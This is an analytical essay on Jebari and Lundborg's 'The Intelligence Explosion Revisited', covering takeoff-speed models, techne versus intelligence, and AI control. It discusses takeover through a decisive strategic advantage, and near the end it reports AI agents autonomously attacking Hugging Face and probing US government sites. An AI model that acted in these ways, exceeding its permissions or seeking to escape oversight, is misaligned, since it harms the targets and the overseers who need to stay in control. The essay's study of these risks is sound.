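# Jebari and Lundborg's "The Intelligence Explosion Revisited"

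## What argument were Jebari and Lundborg answering?

*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018), by Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg, is an eight-page philosophical paper about whether artificial intelligence could suddenly become far more capable than humans. Jebari is a philosopher at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, and Lundborg then worked at Wrapp, a Stockholm company. The journal *Foresight* published the paper online on 8 October 2018 and in its issue of 11 March 2019. Jebari and Lundborg distinguish an individual's intelligence from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, including by using tools. They conclude that if machines overtook people in techne, the transition would probably be prolonged rather than explosive. They also conclude that human organisations could control AI, so effort should go into strategies for controlling it rather than strategies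 that assume control is impossible.

Jebari and Lundborg were answering Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued that a superintelligence could pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a comparably great and permanent loss. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds across nearly all cognitive domains. In their abstract, Jebari and Lundborg describe Bostrom's claim as the basis of the sub-discipline of AI risk. They name only Bostrom there, but he was developing an argument about fifty years old, and its weak point is easier to see in the original version.

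### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War, gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Bostrom thinks Good may have been the first to state the essentials of the scenario. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea to something Good wrote in 1959. He also lists a looser forerunner from 1951, in which Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long.

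Good's own statement takes only a few sentences. Spelled out, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at designing machines. If people designed it, it can design a machine better than itself.
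4. The better machine is also a better designer, so it can design a better machine again, and so can each machine after it.
5. So machine intelligence shoots upward in an "intelligence explosion" and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good inferred that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge includes this condition when he quotes the passage in his essay *Technological Singularity*, but some other quotations omit it. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

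The first three steps are hard to dispute because they follow largely from the definition. A machine that beats everyone at everything intellectual also beats them at engineering. The weak point is the move from step 4 to step 5. Step 4 yields an endless series of better machines, but it doesn't establish how much better each one is, and endless improvement need not amount to an explosion. Suppose the first machine has a level of 1 and the gains are a half, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on. The machines improve forever but never reach 2. Or suppose each generation doubles the level of the one before but takes twice as long to build, so that the first doubling takes one year, the second two and the third four. Ten doublings then take 1,023 years.

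To get from step 4 to step 5, Good has to assume that each improved machine takes no longer to make the next improvement than its predecessor took to make the last one. That may be true. A better designer works faster, but it also faces a harder design problem, because the machine it has to improve on is already very capable. The definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't determine which effect is larger.

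### Bostrom's rate equation

Bostrom takes up the argument at this point, asking in *Superintelligence* how long the "takeoff" would last, the passage from a machine roughly as capable as a human adult to one vastly more capable than all of present humanity combined. His "human baseline" is a representative adult with access to the information sources and technological aids of a developed country. The baseline therefore includes more than an unaided brain, which matters because "The Intelligence Explosion Revisited" centers on the difference between intelligence and techne.

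Bostrom then writes:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system more intelligent, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement under a given amount of effort. Bostrom calls the expression "merely qualitative", since nobody has units for any of the three quantities. It is useful because it splits Good's missing premise into two questions that we can at least collect evidence about.

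Bostrom expects effort to rise in two phases. At first, most of the optimization power comes from outside the system, from the project's engineers and from chip makers and computer scientists elsewhere whose results the project can use. When a system reaches human level, its promise draws in money, staff and computing power. Later the system may reach what Bostrom calls the crossover, where it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. After that, any gain in its capability also increases the effort going into the next improvement. This is recursive self-improvement, the part of the model that incorporates Good's chain of machines.

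Bostrom is less sure about recalcitrance, but thinks it could well drop around human level. Programmers might lack a single key insight, and finding it could take the system from below human level to far above it. Or a machine might read with a ten-year-old's understanding but at a machine's speed, and so master the Library of Congress within a few weeks. Hardware may also be cheap to add. If a program runs on a PC, a million dollars could multiply its computing power by thousands, though Bostrom says a program that already needs a supercomputer would be much more expensive to scale. By contrast, he thinks the recalcitrance of human organisations and networks is high. People put vast effort into making them more efficient, but humanity's total capacity grows by perhaps a couple of percent a year.

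*Superintelligence 6*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, sets out this chapter as a ten-step argument. One step is that recalcitrance, the denominator in the book's equation for how fast intelligence grows, will not increase much between the crossover and superintelligence. This is Good's premise in another form. The guide's author, who doubts that the argument works, cites no page of the book for this step.

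### How much depends on recalcitrance

Two simple cases show how sensitive the outcome is. In both, the system does all the work of improving itself, so optimization power equals its level of intelligence, I, which starts at 1. Time, t, is measured in years.

In the first case recalcitrance is constant, at 1/ln 2, or about 1.44. The equation becomes

dI/dt = (ln 2) I

and its solution is I = 2^t. The level doubles every year. It reaches 1,024 after ten years, which is extraordinary growth, but the pace in percentage terms never changes.

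In the second case recalcitrance falls as the system improves, and equals 2/I. Then

dI/dt = I²/2

Dividing both sides by I² and integrating gives 1/I = 1 − t/2, so I = 1/(1 − t/2). The level reaches 2 after one year, 4 after a year and a half, and 8 after a year and three-quarters. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … adds up to 2, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. At t = 2 the formula has no finite value. The level passes 1,024 about 17 hours earlier. No real machine can follow this curve all the way to t = 2, so some part of the model must fail before then.

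Recalcitrance could also rise. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) shows that if optimization power and recalcitrance both increase linearly with intelligence, the growth rate levels off at a constant and there is no explosion. In the simplest version, both equal I, so dI/dt = 1 and I = 1 + t. Each doubling then takes twice as long as the last, as with the machines in the earlier example.

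| Years | Recalcitrance constant | Recalcitrance falling | Recalcitrance rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 1.75 | 3.4 | 8 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 4 | no finite value | 3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | – | 11 |

All three systems exactly double in the first year, so someone who knew only their levels at the start and end of that year could not tell which of the three futures would follow.

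Benthall also writes, mistakenly, that Bostrom does not mention the possibility of rising recalcitrance. Bostrom notes that people often make the easiest improvements first, leaving the harder ones for later, and holds that a fast takeoff could happen even if recalcitrance rises moderately, provided that optimization power grows quickly enough. The two disagree about how likely a steep rise is.

Bostrom's own illustration resembles the second case, with outside help added. At first, a constant outside effort doubles the system's capability every 18 months, roughly in line with past progress in hardware and software. This implies that recalcitrance is falling in inverse proportion to capability. If this continues past the crossover, where the system's own contribution equals the outside effort, the next doubling takes 7.5 months. Capability has grown a thousandfold shortly before the formula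 breaks down, which happens 18 months after the crossover, the same time that outside effort alone took to double capability once.

Bostrom says that these curves are for illustration only and that growth would slow as a system neared the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reply to a critical review of the book, relies on those caveats and adds that Bostrom's position does not require intelligence to be a single measurable number. That is a fair defence, but if the curves are only illustrations, the equations show which growth would follow from which pattern of recalcitrance and provide no evidence about the pattern that real systems will follow. That evidence has to come from the informal considerations about missing insights, unread libraries and cheap hardware, which show that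 recalcitrance could fall, not that it will.

### Why speed matters to the risk

Bostrom sorts takeoffs by how long they last.

A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries. In that time, governments could try one approach after another, train new experts and negotiate treaties. Most preparations made before the takeoff would become obsolete as people found better ones.

A moderate takeoff takes months or years. People would have some chance to respond, but not enough time to build new political systems or security protocols, so they would have to rely on existing ones.

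A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days. Hardly anyone would have time to deliberate, and humanity's fate would depend on preparations already in place.

These are lengths of calendar time. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* mentions the objection that the amount of work needed to make the systems safe may matter more, though it is harder to measure.

Bostrom admits that a fast or moderate takeoff would have no precedent. The Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries, and the Agricultural Revolution took centuries to millennia. He still thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one because of the two-part argument about effort and recalcitrance, but he accepts that a slow one can't be ruled out.

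A fast takeoff leaves little time to respond, and it also makes it more likely that the leading project will have no rivals. If a takeoff lasts days, the first project to begin will almost certainly finish before any other starts, and it may then hold what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time and keep one another in check. To estimate realistic gaps between competitors, Bostrom looks at six military and space technologies of the Cold War. The gap between the leader and the nearest follower ranged from about one month, for putting a human into space, to about 60 months, for missiles carrying several separately aimed warheads. These gaps are longer than a fast takeoff but shorter than a slow one.

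Neither point makes a superintelligence dangerous unless its goals are bad for us. In Benthall's reconstruction of the book, the remaining premises are that almost any intelligent system will come to seek more intelligence as a means to its other goals, and that a machine's goals are unlikely to match human values. Speed makes the loss from a badly chosen goal permanent, because it removes the chance to notice and correct the error while people, or other machines, still can.

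A successful argument for a gradual transition would therefore remove much of the support for Bostrom's conclusion without settling anything about machine goals. But showing that the transition will take longer than a few days would not be enough, because even a year-long takeoff could let whoever started first take control of the world. Bostrom describes a takeoff in which a project takes nine months to go from human level to the crossover, then three more to reach strong superintelligence. If one project starts six months ahead of its nearest rival, the rival is still three months short of its own crossover when the leader finishes, and the leader can shut it down.

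## What does the paper argue, and what does its argument need?

Jebari and Lundborg argue for a gradual transition by asking how long a machine would take to surpass people in techne rather than in intelligence. Techne varies more from person to person than intelligence does. The account below is based on the paper's published abstract, and the numbered steps and unstated premises are my reconstruction.

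### Intelligence and techne

Jebari and Lundborg use "intelligence" to mean an individual's cognitive capacity. They use "techne" (ancient Greek for craft or skill) to mean a more general ability to solve problems, for example by using technological artifacts.

A surgeon in a modern hospital can remove an inflamed appendix within an hour or so because she has anaesthetics, sterile instruments, a trained team and modern knowledge of infection. Alone on an uninhabited island with no equipment, she couldn't do it, though she would do just as well on a reasoning test. If she had grown up with the same natural ability but without any modern knowledge, she wouldn't even know that the appendix was the trouble. Her intelligence is about the same in all three cases, but she has far less techne in the last two. According to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a single human with no aids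 and no education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

The words "for example" in the definition leave it unclear how much besides artifacts belongs to techne. Knowledge is the important case, and Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, separates it more sharply from intelligence by comparing two systems with the same accessible knowledge and computing budget. Each system proposes hypotheses, and the more intelligent one is the one whose hypotheses do better when tested. Any improvement a system gets from having more accessible knowledge is attributed to knowledge instead.

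Luuk uses the example of Archimedes, whose mind he considers equal to Einstein's. He places Archimedes at about 150, Leibniz at 600 and Einstein at 950 on a scale where prehistoric knowledge is 0 and the discovery of relativity is 1,000. Archimedes had no algebraic notation, no calculus and no Michelson–Morley experiment, and Luuk thinks no amount of reasoning could have made up for that. The numbers are impressionistic, but the example shows why Jebari and Lundborg want two words.

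Other writers use "intelligence" broadly enough to include most of techne. *Disjunctive AI scenarios* (2017) recounts that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected 70 definitions of intelligence and concluded that most of them come down to an agent's ability to achieve goals. In that sense, human intelligence has grown enormously since the Stone Age. Jebari and Lundborg also use the word broadly in a follow-up, *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* (2020). In the preprint, they define it as "the ability to change the world in order to attain one's goals" and add, citing their 2018 paper, that the term has many misleading connotations. Their 2018 claim that human intelligence has hardly changed therefore holds only for the narrow meaning.

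### The argument in six steps

1. Human intelligence has not changed much over historical time.
2. Human techne has improved considerably over the same time.
3. Techne varies more between individuals than intelligence does.
4. So if machines overtook people in techne, the transition would probably be prolonged rather than explosive.
5. So human organisations could control AI.
6. So effort should go into ways of controlling AI, not into strategies that assume control is impossible.

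Häggström and Rhodes (2019) read the paper in much the same way in *Guest editorial*, their introduction to the journal issue. They say the paper uses the distinction to argue against a very rapid machine takeover, and that apocalyptic AI scenarios would therefore be less likely than people had suggested.

Steps 1 and 2 fit well with research on how cultures accumulate skill. According to *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, people of fairly modest intelligence who invent and select ideas over generations can produce far more sophisticated tools and practices than any single genius could. One of its examples is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long leaching and toasting make it edible, but amounts of cyanide too small to taste still do serious harm over time. A clever cook who skipped a stage would notice nothing wrong, so the practice lasts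 only if cooks keep doing stages that seem unnecessary to them.

Step 1 can be disputed even in the narrow sense. Raw scores on intelligence tests rose in many countries during the twentieth century (the Flynn effect), and psychologists disagree about how much of the rise reflects a real gain in ability. Still, nobody would explain the difference between a Roman aqueduct and a space station by better brains, and the argument needs little more than that.

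Steps 1 and 2 establish that techne can grow while intelligence stays the same. The reverse may also be possible. A machine might redesign its own reasoning many times in a month and still have no laboratory, no factory and no legal right to sign a contract. An explosion in intelligence, narrowly defined, is therefore compatible with all six steps. The paper's target has to be an explosion in techne, which is also what would give a machine power over people.

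Step 4 is conditional, so it doesn't assert that machines will overtake people. It also gives no dates or numbers for "prolonged", and the length of the transition matters a lot. A two-year transition is prolonged compared with one that takes a weekend, but Bostrom would class it as moderate, and a moderate takeoff can still leave one project in charge of the world.

The move from step 4 to step 5 is the most conjectural part of the reconstruction. The abstract attributes the possibility of control to "some constraints" on the intelligence explosion scenario without listing them. A long transition is the obvious candidate, since it would give organisations time to notice problems and respond. But the claim that organisations "could control" AI is modest and doesn't support step 6 on its own. If they could control AI but had a one-in-ten chance of failing, it would still make sense to spend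 something on planning for failure.

### From a wide range to a long transition

Variation between people probably affects how long a machine takes to overtake them because it determines the distance between the least and most capable person. If people differ little in intelligence, a machine that has just passed the least intelligent person is already close to passing the most intelligent. If they differ greatly in techne, "human level" is a wide band, and a machine could spend years inside it. Bostrom's human baseline is a single representative adult, so it doesn't show how wide that band is.

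The argument works in the following example, whose figures are invented and not Jebari and Lundborg's. Suppose the best-equipped person has 1,024 times the techne of the least equipped, but the most intelligent person has only twice the intelligence of the least intelligent. A machine that doubles in both once a year would then need ten years, or ten doublings, to cross the range of techne, but only one year to cross the range of intelligence.

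Suppose that each doubling after the first takes half as long as the last, as in the earlier case of falling recalcitrance. Ten doublings then take just under two years, while crossing the range of intelligence still takes one year, so a range 512 times as wide adds less than a year. The crossing also ends very suddenly. The machine takes a year and eleven months to go from 1 to 32, then about 22 days to go from 32 to 1,024.

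More generally, if the first doubling takes one year and each later doubling takes r times as long as the one before, n doublings take (1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r) years. When r is below 1, the total stays below 1/(1 − r) years, however many doublings the range contains.

| Each doubling, compared with the last | One doubling | Ten doublings | Upper limit for any range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just as long | 1 year | 10 years | none |
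| 10% shorter | 1 year | 6.5 years | 10 years |
| 20% shorter | 1 year | 4.5 years | 5 years |
| 50% shorter | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years |

So the conclusion also needs the premise that growth does not accelerate sharply. Mild acceleration weakens the conclusion only to a limited extent. The range of techne still takes at least five times as long to cross as the range of intelligence if each doubling is no more than about 17 per cent shorter than the last.

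Growth can also cause trouble without reaching infinity in finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a neglected class of growth that is faster than exponential but has no vertical asymptote. If successive doublings take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total time has no upper limit, but the first ten take only 2.9 years.

Bostrom expects growth to accelerate sharply once a system does most of the work of improving itself, which is a problem for Jebari and Lundborg. Someone who agrees with him can accept that human techne varies enormously and conclude only that the explosion has further to go. The variation makes a prolonged transition more likely if growth is steady, but it isn't evidence that growth will be steady.

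### Does the machine have to climb?

The crossing times also depend on the machine starting at the bottom of the human range and working its way up, which is less obvious than it sounds. The surgeon lost most of her techne the day she landed on the island and would regain it the day a ship took her back to her hospital, without anyone inventing anything in either case.

Much of the variation in techne between individuals, such as a subsistence farmer and an engineer in Stockholm, comes from differences in their access to electricity, machinery, databases, colleagues and credit. Humanity took thousands of years to build up these resources, but a newcomer who gains access to them doesn't have to repeat the process. A machine with an internet connection and a budget could use existing software and hire people, and so start well above the bottom of the range.

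Some techne is hard to acquire through this kind of shortcut. A chip factory takes years to build, and a hospital won't let someone operate just because they have read the textbooks. The argument therefore holds only if the kinds of techne that matter most for power are slow to acquire, or if people restrict what machines can access. Either may be true, but a wide spread between individuals doesn't establish it.

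### Comparing two spreads

Step 3 has its own difficulty because it compares the variances of two different quantities, and variance depends on the unit. Measuring people's heights in centimetres instead of metres makes the variance 10,000 times as large. To say that techne varies more than intelligence, the argument needs a common scale, or at least a way to express each spread as a proportion of its own average. Such proportions only make sense for scales with a true zero.

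IQ scores can't establish how much human intelligence varies as a proportion of the average, because test makers choose both the average and the spread. According to *Intelligence quotient scores among early-treated phenylketonuria patients*, they set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, at 15 for the Wechsler test and 16 for the Stanford–Binet. The spread is therefore 15 per cent of the average on one test and 16 per cent on the other because the designers chose different numbers. If the Wechsler's designers had chosen 30, the measured spread would be twice as large without any change in people's intelligence.

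Haier (2014), in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, warns against treating test scores as units like inches, litres or grams, which have a true zero. *A Misuse of IQ Scores* takes the stricter view that the scores are at best ordinal, meaning that they rank people, but a ten-point gap need not reflect the same difference in ability everywhere on the scale. "Twice the intelligence" in the invented example therefore has no meaning in IQ points and can't be read as 140 against 70.

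Techne is no easier to measure, because what people can do depends so much on where they are. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* cites Robert Burke's 1860 expedition into the Australian desert as a case where advanced technology didn't help in making the crossing. Other people have lived in inland deserts thanks to their hunting practices, tools and rules about food. In a city, Burke probably had more techne than they did, but in the desert he probably had less. Measuring them all on one scale requires deciding how much each setting counts.

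We could avoid both problems by giving people the same task twice, once with their tools and once without. Whether tools widened or narrowed the differences between people would depend on the task. Some people could multiply two ten-digit numbers unaided in minutes, while many would never finish. With calculators they would all finish in seconds, so techne varies less than unaided ability on this task. Tools have the opposite effect on forecasting next week's weather. Nearly everyone is bad at it without instruments, but someone with satellites and a supercomputer does far better than someone with a barometer. Step 3 is easy to believe for tasks that depend on scarce and expensive equipment, and those may well be the tasks that matter for power. As a claim about problem-solving in general, it needs a list of problems and a rule for weighting them.

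Researchers who test AI have begun to build more suitable scales. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* sets out scales for how demanding a task is. Zero means no demand, and a task at level 6 would demand twice as much as one at level 3. The first version stops at level 5, because human and machine raters struggle to make finer distinctions with a single scoring guide. If people attempted tasks on such a scale with and without their usual tools, researchers could measure the spread in their results in the same unit both times.

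## Are its conclusions about speed and human control right?

People are slow to pass techne on. A surgeon needs more than a decade of education and training, and so does whoever replaces her when she retires. But a developer that has trained a program to plan operations can run a thousand copies the same day if it has enough computers, and every copy starts with everything the first one learned. The developer can also train the program on humanity's written record. So machines have a second shortcut besides access to existing tools. Human techne varies widely partly because people learn slowly, and machines needn't learn slowly.

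### Chollet, Yudkowsky and the game of Go

François Chollet and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about much the same thing in 2017, the year before Jebari and Lundborg's paper. Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, argued in his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that our problem-solving ability lies largely in our civilisation and not in individual brains, so a better brain would achieve little by itself. He pointed to children who grew up in the wild and could no longer learn a language after returning to human society.

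Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He noted that the visual cortex also fails to develop properly in a child who never sees light, but it doesn't follow that light supplies most of the cortex's design. Similarly, a brain may need human company to develop, but not get most of its ability from that company.

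Yudkowsky's main counterexample is Go. Human players learn from a vast store of past games and from stronger opponents, and even a very talented person who reinvented the game alone would lose to a low-ranked professional. DeepMind's program AlphaGo started by learning from human games. Less than two years later, its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with no human games and far surpassed human players after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky asks why general problem-solving should be different, given that human civilisation had no outside teacher either.

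One difference is that a computer can play a whole game of Go in moments and determine the winner with certainty, whereas testing whether a drug is safe after five years takes five years. In the earlier example of bitter manioc, nobody could have discovered the full recipe in three days, because the harm from skipping a stage took so long to appear, but a machine can now read the recipe in a fraction of a second. Machines can therefore take over old techne quickly if someone has written it down, but they can't develop new techne faster than it can be tested.

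Copying also transfers only what a program can store, not what Luuk calls control, meaning the actions that a system can carry out with its permissions, tools and physical access. The copying objection to Jebari and Lundborg's argument is therefore strong where techne is mostly knowledge, and much weaker where it depends on equipment or permission. The objection still has force in computer work, where the equipment is often a rented server and the permission is often a password.

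### How short can the feedback loop get?

For an explosion, machines would have to keep adding to techne, not just take over what already exists, and every addition takes time. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, analyses this delay in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He calls it the generation time, which is how long the feedback loop takes to get from one improvement to the next. The smooth rate equations discussed earlier leave it out because in them every tiny gain feeds back immediately.

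Ord instead models capability as rising in steps. He proves that it can reach infinity in a finite time only if the gains add up without limit while the generation times shrink towards zero fast enough to have a finite total. If every generation takes at least a day, only finitely many fit into a year, and their finite gains can't add up to infinity.

If each round of improvement takes a fixed time, growth can't become infinite in a finite period, but it can still be very hard to manage. Suppose each round takes a month and adds the square of the current level. In a continuous equation, that rule produces infinite growth in a finite time. In monthly steps, the level stays finite, but it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in five months.

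Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. His examples range from seconds for redesigning the software that directs a model's work, to months for improving the main stage of training, to decades for replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips. The slowest improvements depend on factories, which fits Jebari and Lundborg's argument. Ord finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI took over the research, then settle at a steady and very fast percentage rate, and eventually level off. But he warns that even a simple tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into every year. The transition could therefore be over before a government had passed a law about it, even if growth was never explosive in the mathematical sense.

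### How much faster could a better thinker make discoveries?

Luuk models discovery as a search through a pool of hypotheses, most of which lead nowhere. An agent finds out which are useful only by testing them. Its intelligence, β, is the probability that it picks the best hypothesis available. The rest of the time it picks at random, and finds a useful one with probability r, the useful share of the pool. The chance that its next test succeeds is therefore

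β + (1 − β)r

If two agents' tests take equally long, the more intelligent agent's speed advantage is the ratio of their chances of picking a useful hypothesis. This ratio can't exceed the ratio of their intelligence levels. Suppose a person picks the best hypothesis one time in ten and a machine does so nine times in ten. The machine can then be at most nine times as fast. It is 6.2 times as fast if one hypothesis in 20 is useful, but only 1.7 times as fast if half of them are, because someone choosing at random would then pick a useful one half the time.

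In Luuk's simulations, an agent that always picked the best hypothesis needed an average of 902 units of time to make every discovery it could when the tests were physical, and 9.4 when they were digital. Most of that gap comes from his assumption that a physical test takes 100 times as long as a digital one. But in this model, whether the tests are physical or digital also matters more than how well the agent chooses. An agent that picked the best hypothesis only a tenth of the time finished the digital search in about 90 units, a tenth of the time the perfect agent needed for the physical one.

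Several features of the model favour this result. The length of a test is fixed, so agents can't invent instruments that make later tests quicker, though Luuk accepts that real researchers do this. Each test gives only a yes or a no. Agents don't combine earlier results into new ideas or race against rivals, and their intelligence stays the same throughout a run. He argues that discoveries that open up further hypotheses stand in for self-improvement, but Good and Bostrom had in mind an agent that gets better at choosing, which the model doesn't include.

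The bound is also low only if people are already good at choosing hypotheses. If human researchers pick the best hypothesis one time in a thousand, a perfect chooser could be up to 1,000 times as fast. Luuk concedes that purely digital work may allow very rapid progress, which matters a great deal because people do AI research mostly on computers.

### What have researchers measured?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that this task length doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software-based tasks, or grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, the ten doublings in the earlier crossing-time example would take three years.

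Task length is closer to techne than an IQ score is, because the models use tools to do the work, but it covers only a narrow part of techne. Ord points out that it could rise to infinity just because a model became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test. Models do worse on tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

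Real workplaces are also harder for AI than tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations from METR's data with AI's performance inside two companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated tasks are 33 times as long as those that models manage at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google. Jebari and Lundborg's distinction would lead us to expect roughly this, since doing a tidy task well is different from getting something done in a large organisation. Naam finds that the gap is growing. If it stayed at 33-fold, it would amount to a delay of only about 18 months at METR's rate of doubling.

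In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested judgement about experiments separately from the skill of running them. In eight AI research tasks, a person or a model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments on a single chip. Experts made at least two attempts at each task, and the best attempt set the standard. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as that standard (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

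This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of the models' final results has doubled only every 14.6 months. Both measures come from the same experiments, yet ten doublings would take about two and a half years on the first and twelve years on the second. Any estimate of how prolonged the transition will be therefore depends on which measure is used.

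Because people and models had the same assistant and the same chip, the test held much of their techne constant. It comes closer to measuring intelligence in Jebari and Lundborg's narrow sense, though the models may also have drawn on more knowledge. Opus 5.5's lead therefore doesn't show that it can do more than a research team with a budget and thousands of chips. The tasks also suited machines, since scoring an attempt typically took less than ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to make that drop statistically significant, however, and the experts hadn't attempted the harder version. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a wholly new component, nor did any of the experts' submissions.

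### Can intelligence replace computing power?

A researcher who is better at judging experiments needs fewer of them. It is harder to say whether such a researcher could keep making progress with a fixed stock of computers, and this may be the most important empirical question here for Jebari and Lundborg's argument. Computers are technological artifacts, so access to them is part of techne. If clever researchers can make do without more computers, intelligence can substitute for techne; otherwise, an intelligence explosion has to wait for people to build more data centres.

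Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle this with 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a company replaces one input with another when their relative prices change. If it is above 1, extra thinking can make up for scarce computing power, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually holds research back, however many researchers there are.

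Whitfill and Wu's simplest model gave an estimate of 2.58, which suggested that researchers and computing power can easily replace each other. But experiments need more computing power as the leading models grow. When Whitfill and Wu instead counted the large experiments a company could run, the estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they can also run more large experiments. An explosion from better software alone would then require each improvement to make the next so much easier that human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

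The same data thus support opposite conclusions, and the data are rough. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. They also left out any contribution AI made to the research.

More recent evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that progress is speeding up. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic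 redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain.

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might accelerate its own development, concludes in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that a doubling of speed without a computing shortage shows that computing power is not yet a tight limit, though it could become one later. Davidson moved strongly towards expecting AI to automate AI research soon, but only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion to follow.

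### Does a gradual transition leave people in control?

None of these measurements suggests a takeoff in hours or days, so Jebari and Lundborg have so far been right to doubt one. But for work done on computers, the measured rates point to a transition over years rather than decades, which Bostrom would call a moderate takeoff. The case for a longer transition is stronger where progress depends on laboratories, factories and hospitals.

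How much a few years would help depends on how fast organisations react. Suppose a company reviews its systems thoroughly every six months. If capability doubles every two years, the system at each review is about 1.2 times as capable as at the last one. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the system is about 3.2 times as capable, and the company may be checking it with tests designed for something much weaker. Ord expects AI-driven research to speed up capabilities more than it speeds up safety research or deliberation inside companies, so organisations could fall further behind even without explosive growth.

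Organisations also have to recognise the danger, and mathematics is of little help. Ord shows that without strong assumptions about the form of growth, no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion.

Jebari and Lundborg's distinction suggests one good reason for optimism, though they don't spell it out in their abstract. Organisations own the data centres, bank accounts and laboratories, so a machine more intelligent than anyone who works there may still have much less techne than the organisation. Luuk adds compulsory approvals to his digital simulation to see what this advantage could achieve. The approvals slow a highly intelligent agent almost fivefold, from 10.5 to 51.5 units of time, and an ordinary agent only from 90 to 146. The intelligent agent still finishes first, but it wastes so little time elsewhere that most of its schedule goes on waiting for permission.

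The approvals work only while the organisation requires them, and a system is more useful when it can act without asking. Luuk expects commercial pressure to lead organisations to give AI systems broad permissions and gradually remove the approval steps. A machine might therefore never need to overtake an organisation in techne by its own efforts, because the organisation may give it access.

Events in 2026 offer evidence on both sides. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) describes an autonomous cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI stopped training its latest models until it was confident that it had additional safeguards. So a leading developer lost control of its agents well before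 anyone had built a superintelligence, but it was later willing to halt its most valuable work. It did so in response to harm or near misses, and learning that way is reasonable only if the early mistakes are survivable.

One company's pause doesn't bind its rivals. Condon notes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown, and that President Trump had agreed with President Xi to share information about AI dangers. Trump still ruled out "putting on brakes" because, he said, the United States was ahead of China and meant to stay there.

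Slower growth does make this problem easier, which is a point in Jebari and Lundborg's favour. Suppose one of two equally capable companies pauses for three months while the other carries on. If capability doubles every two years, the rival will be about 9 per cent ahead when the pause ends, a gap the first company might accept for the sake of safety. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, the rival will be 78 per cent ahead, and the first company has a much stronger reason not to pause unless its rival does too.

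## How was the paper received?

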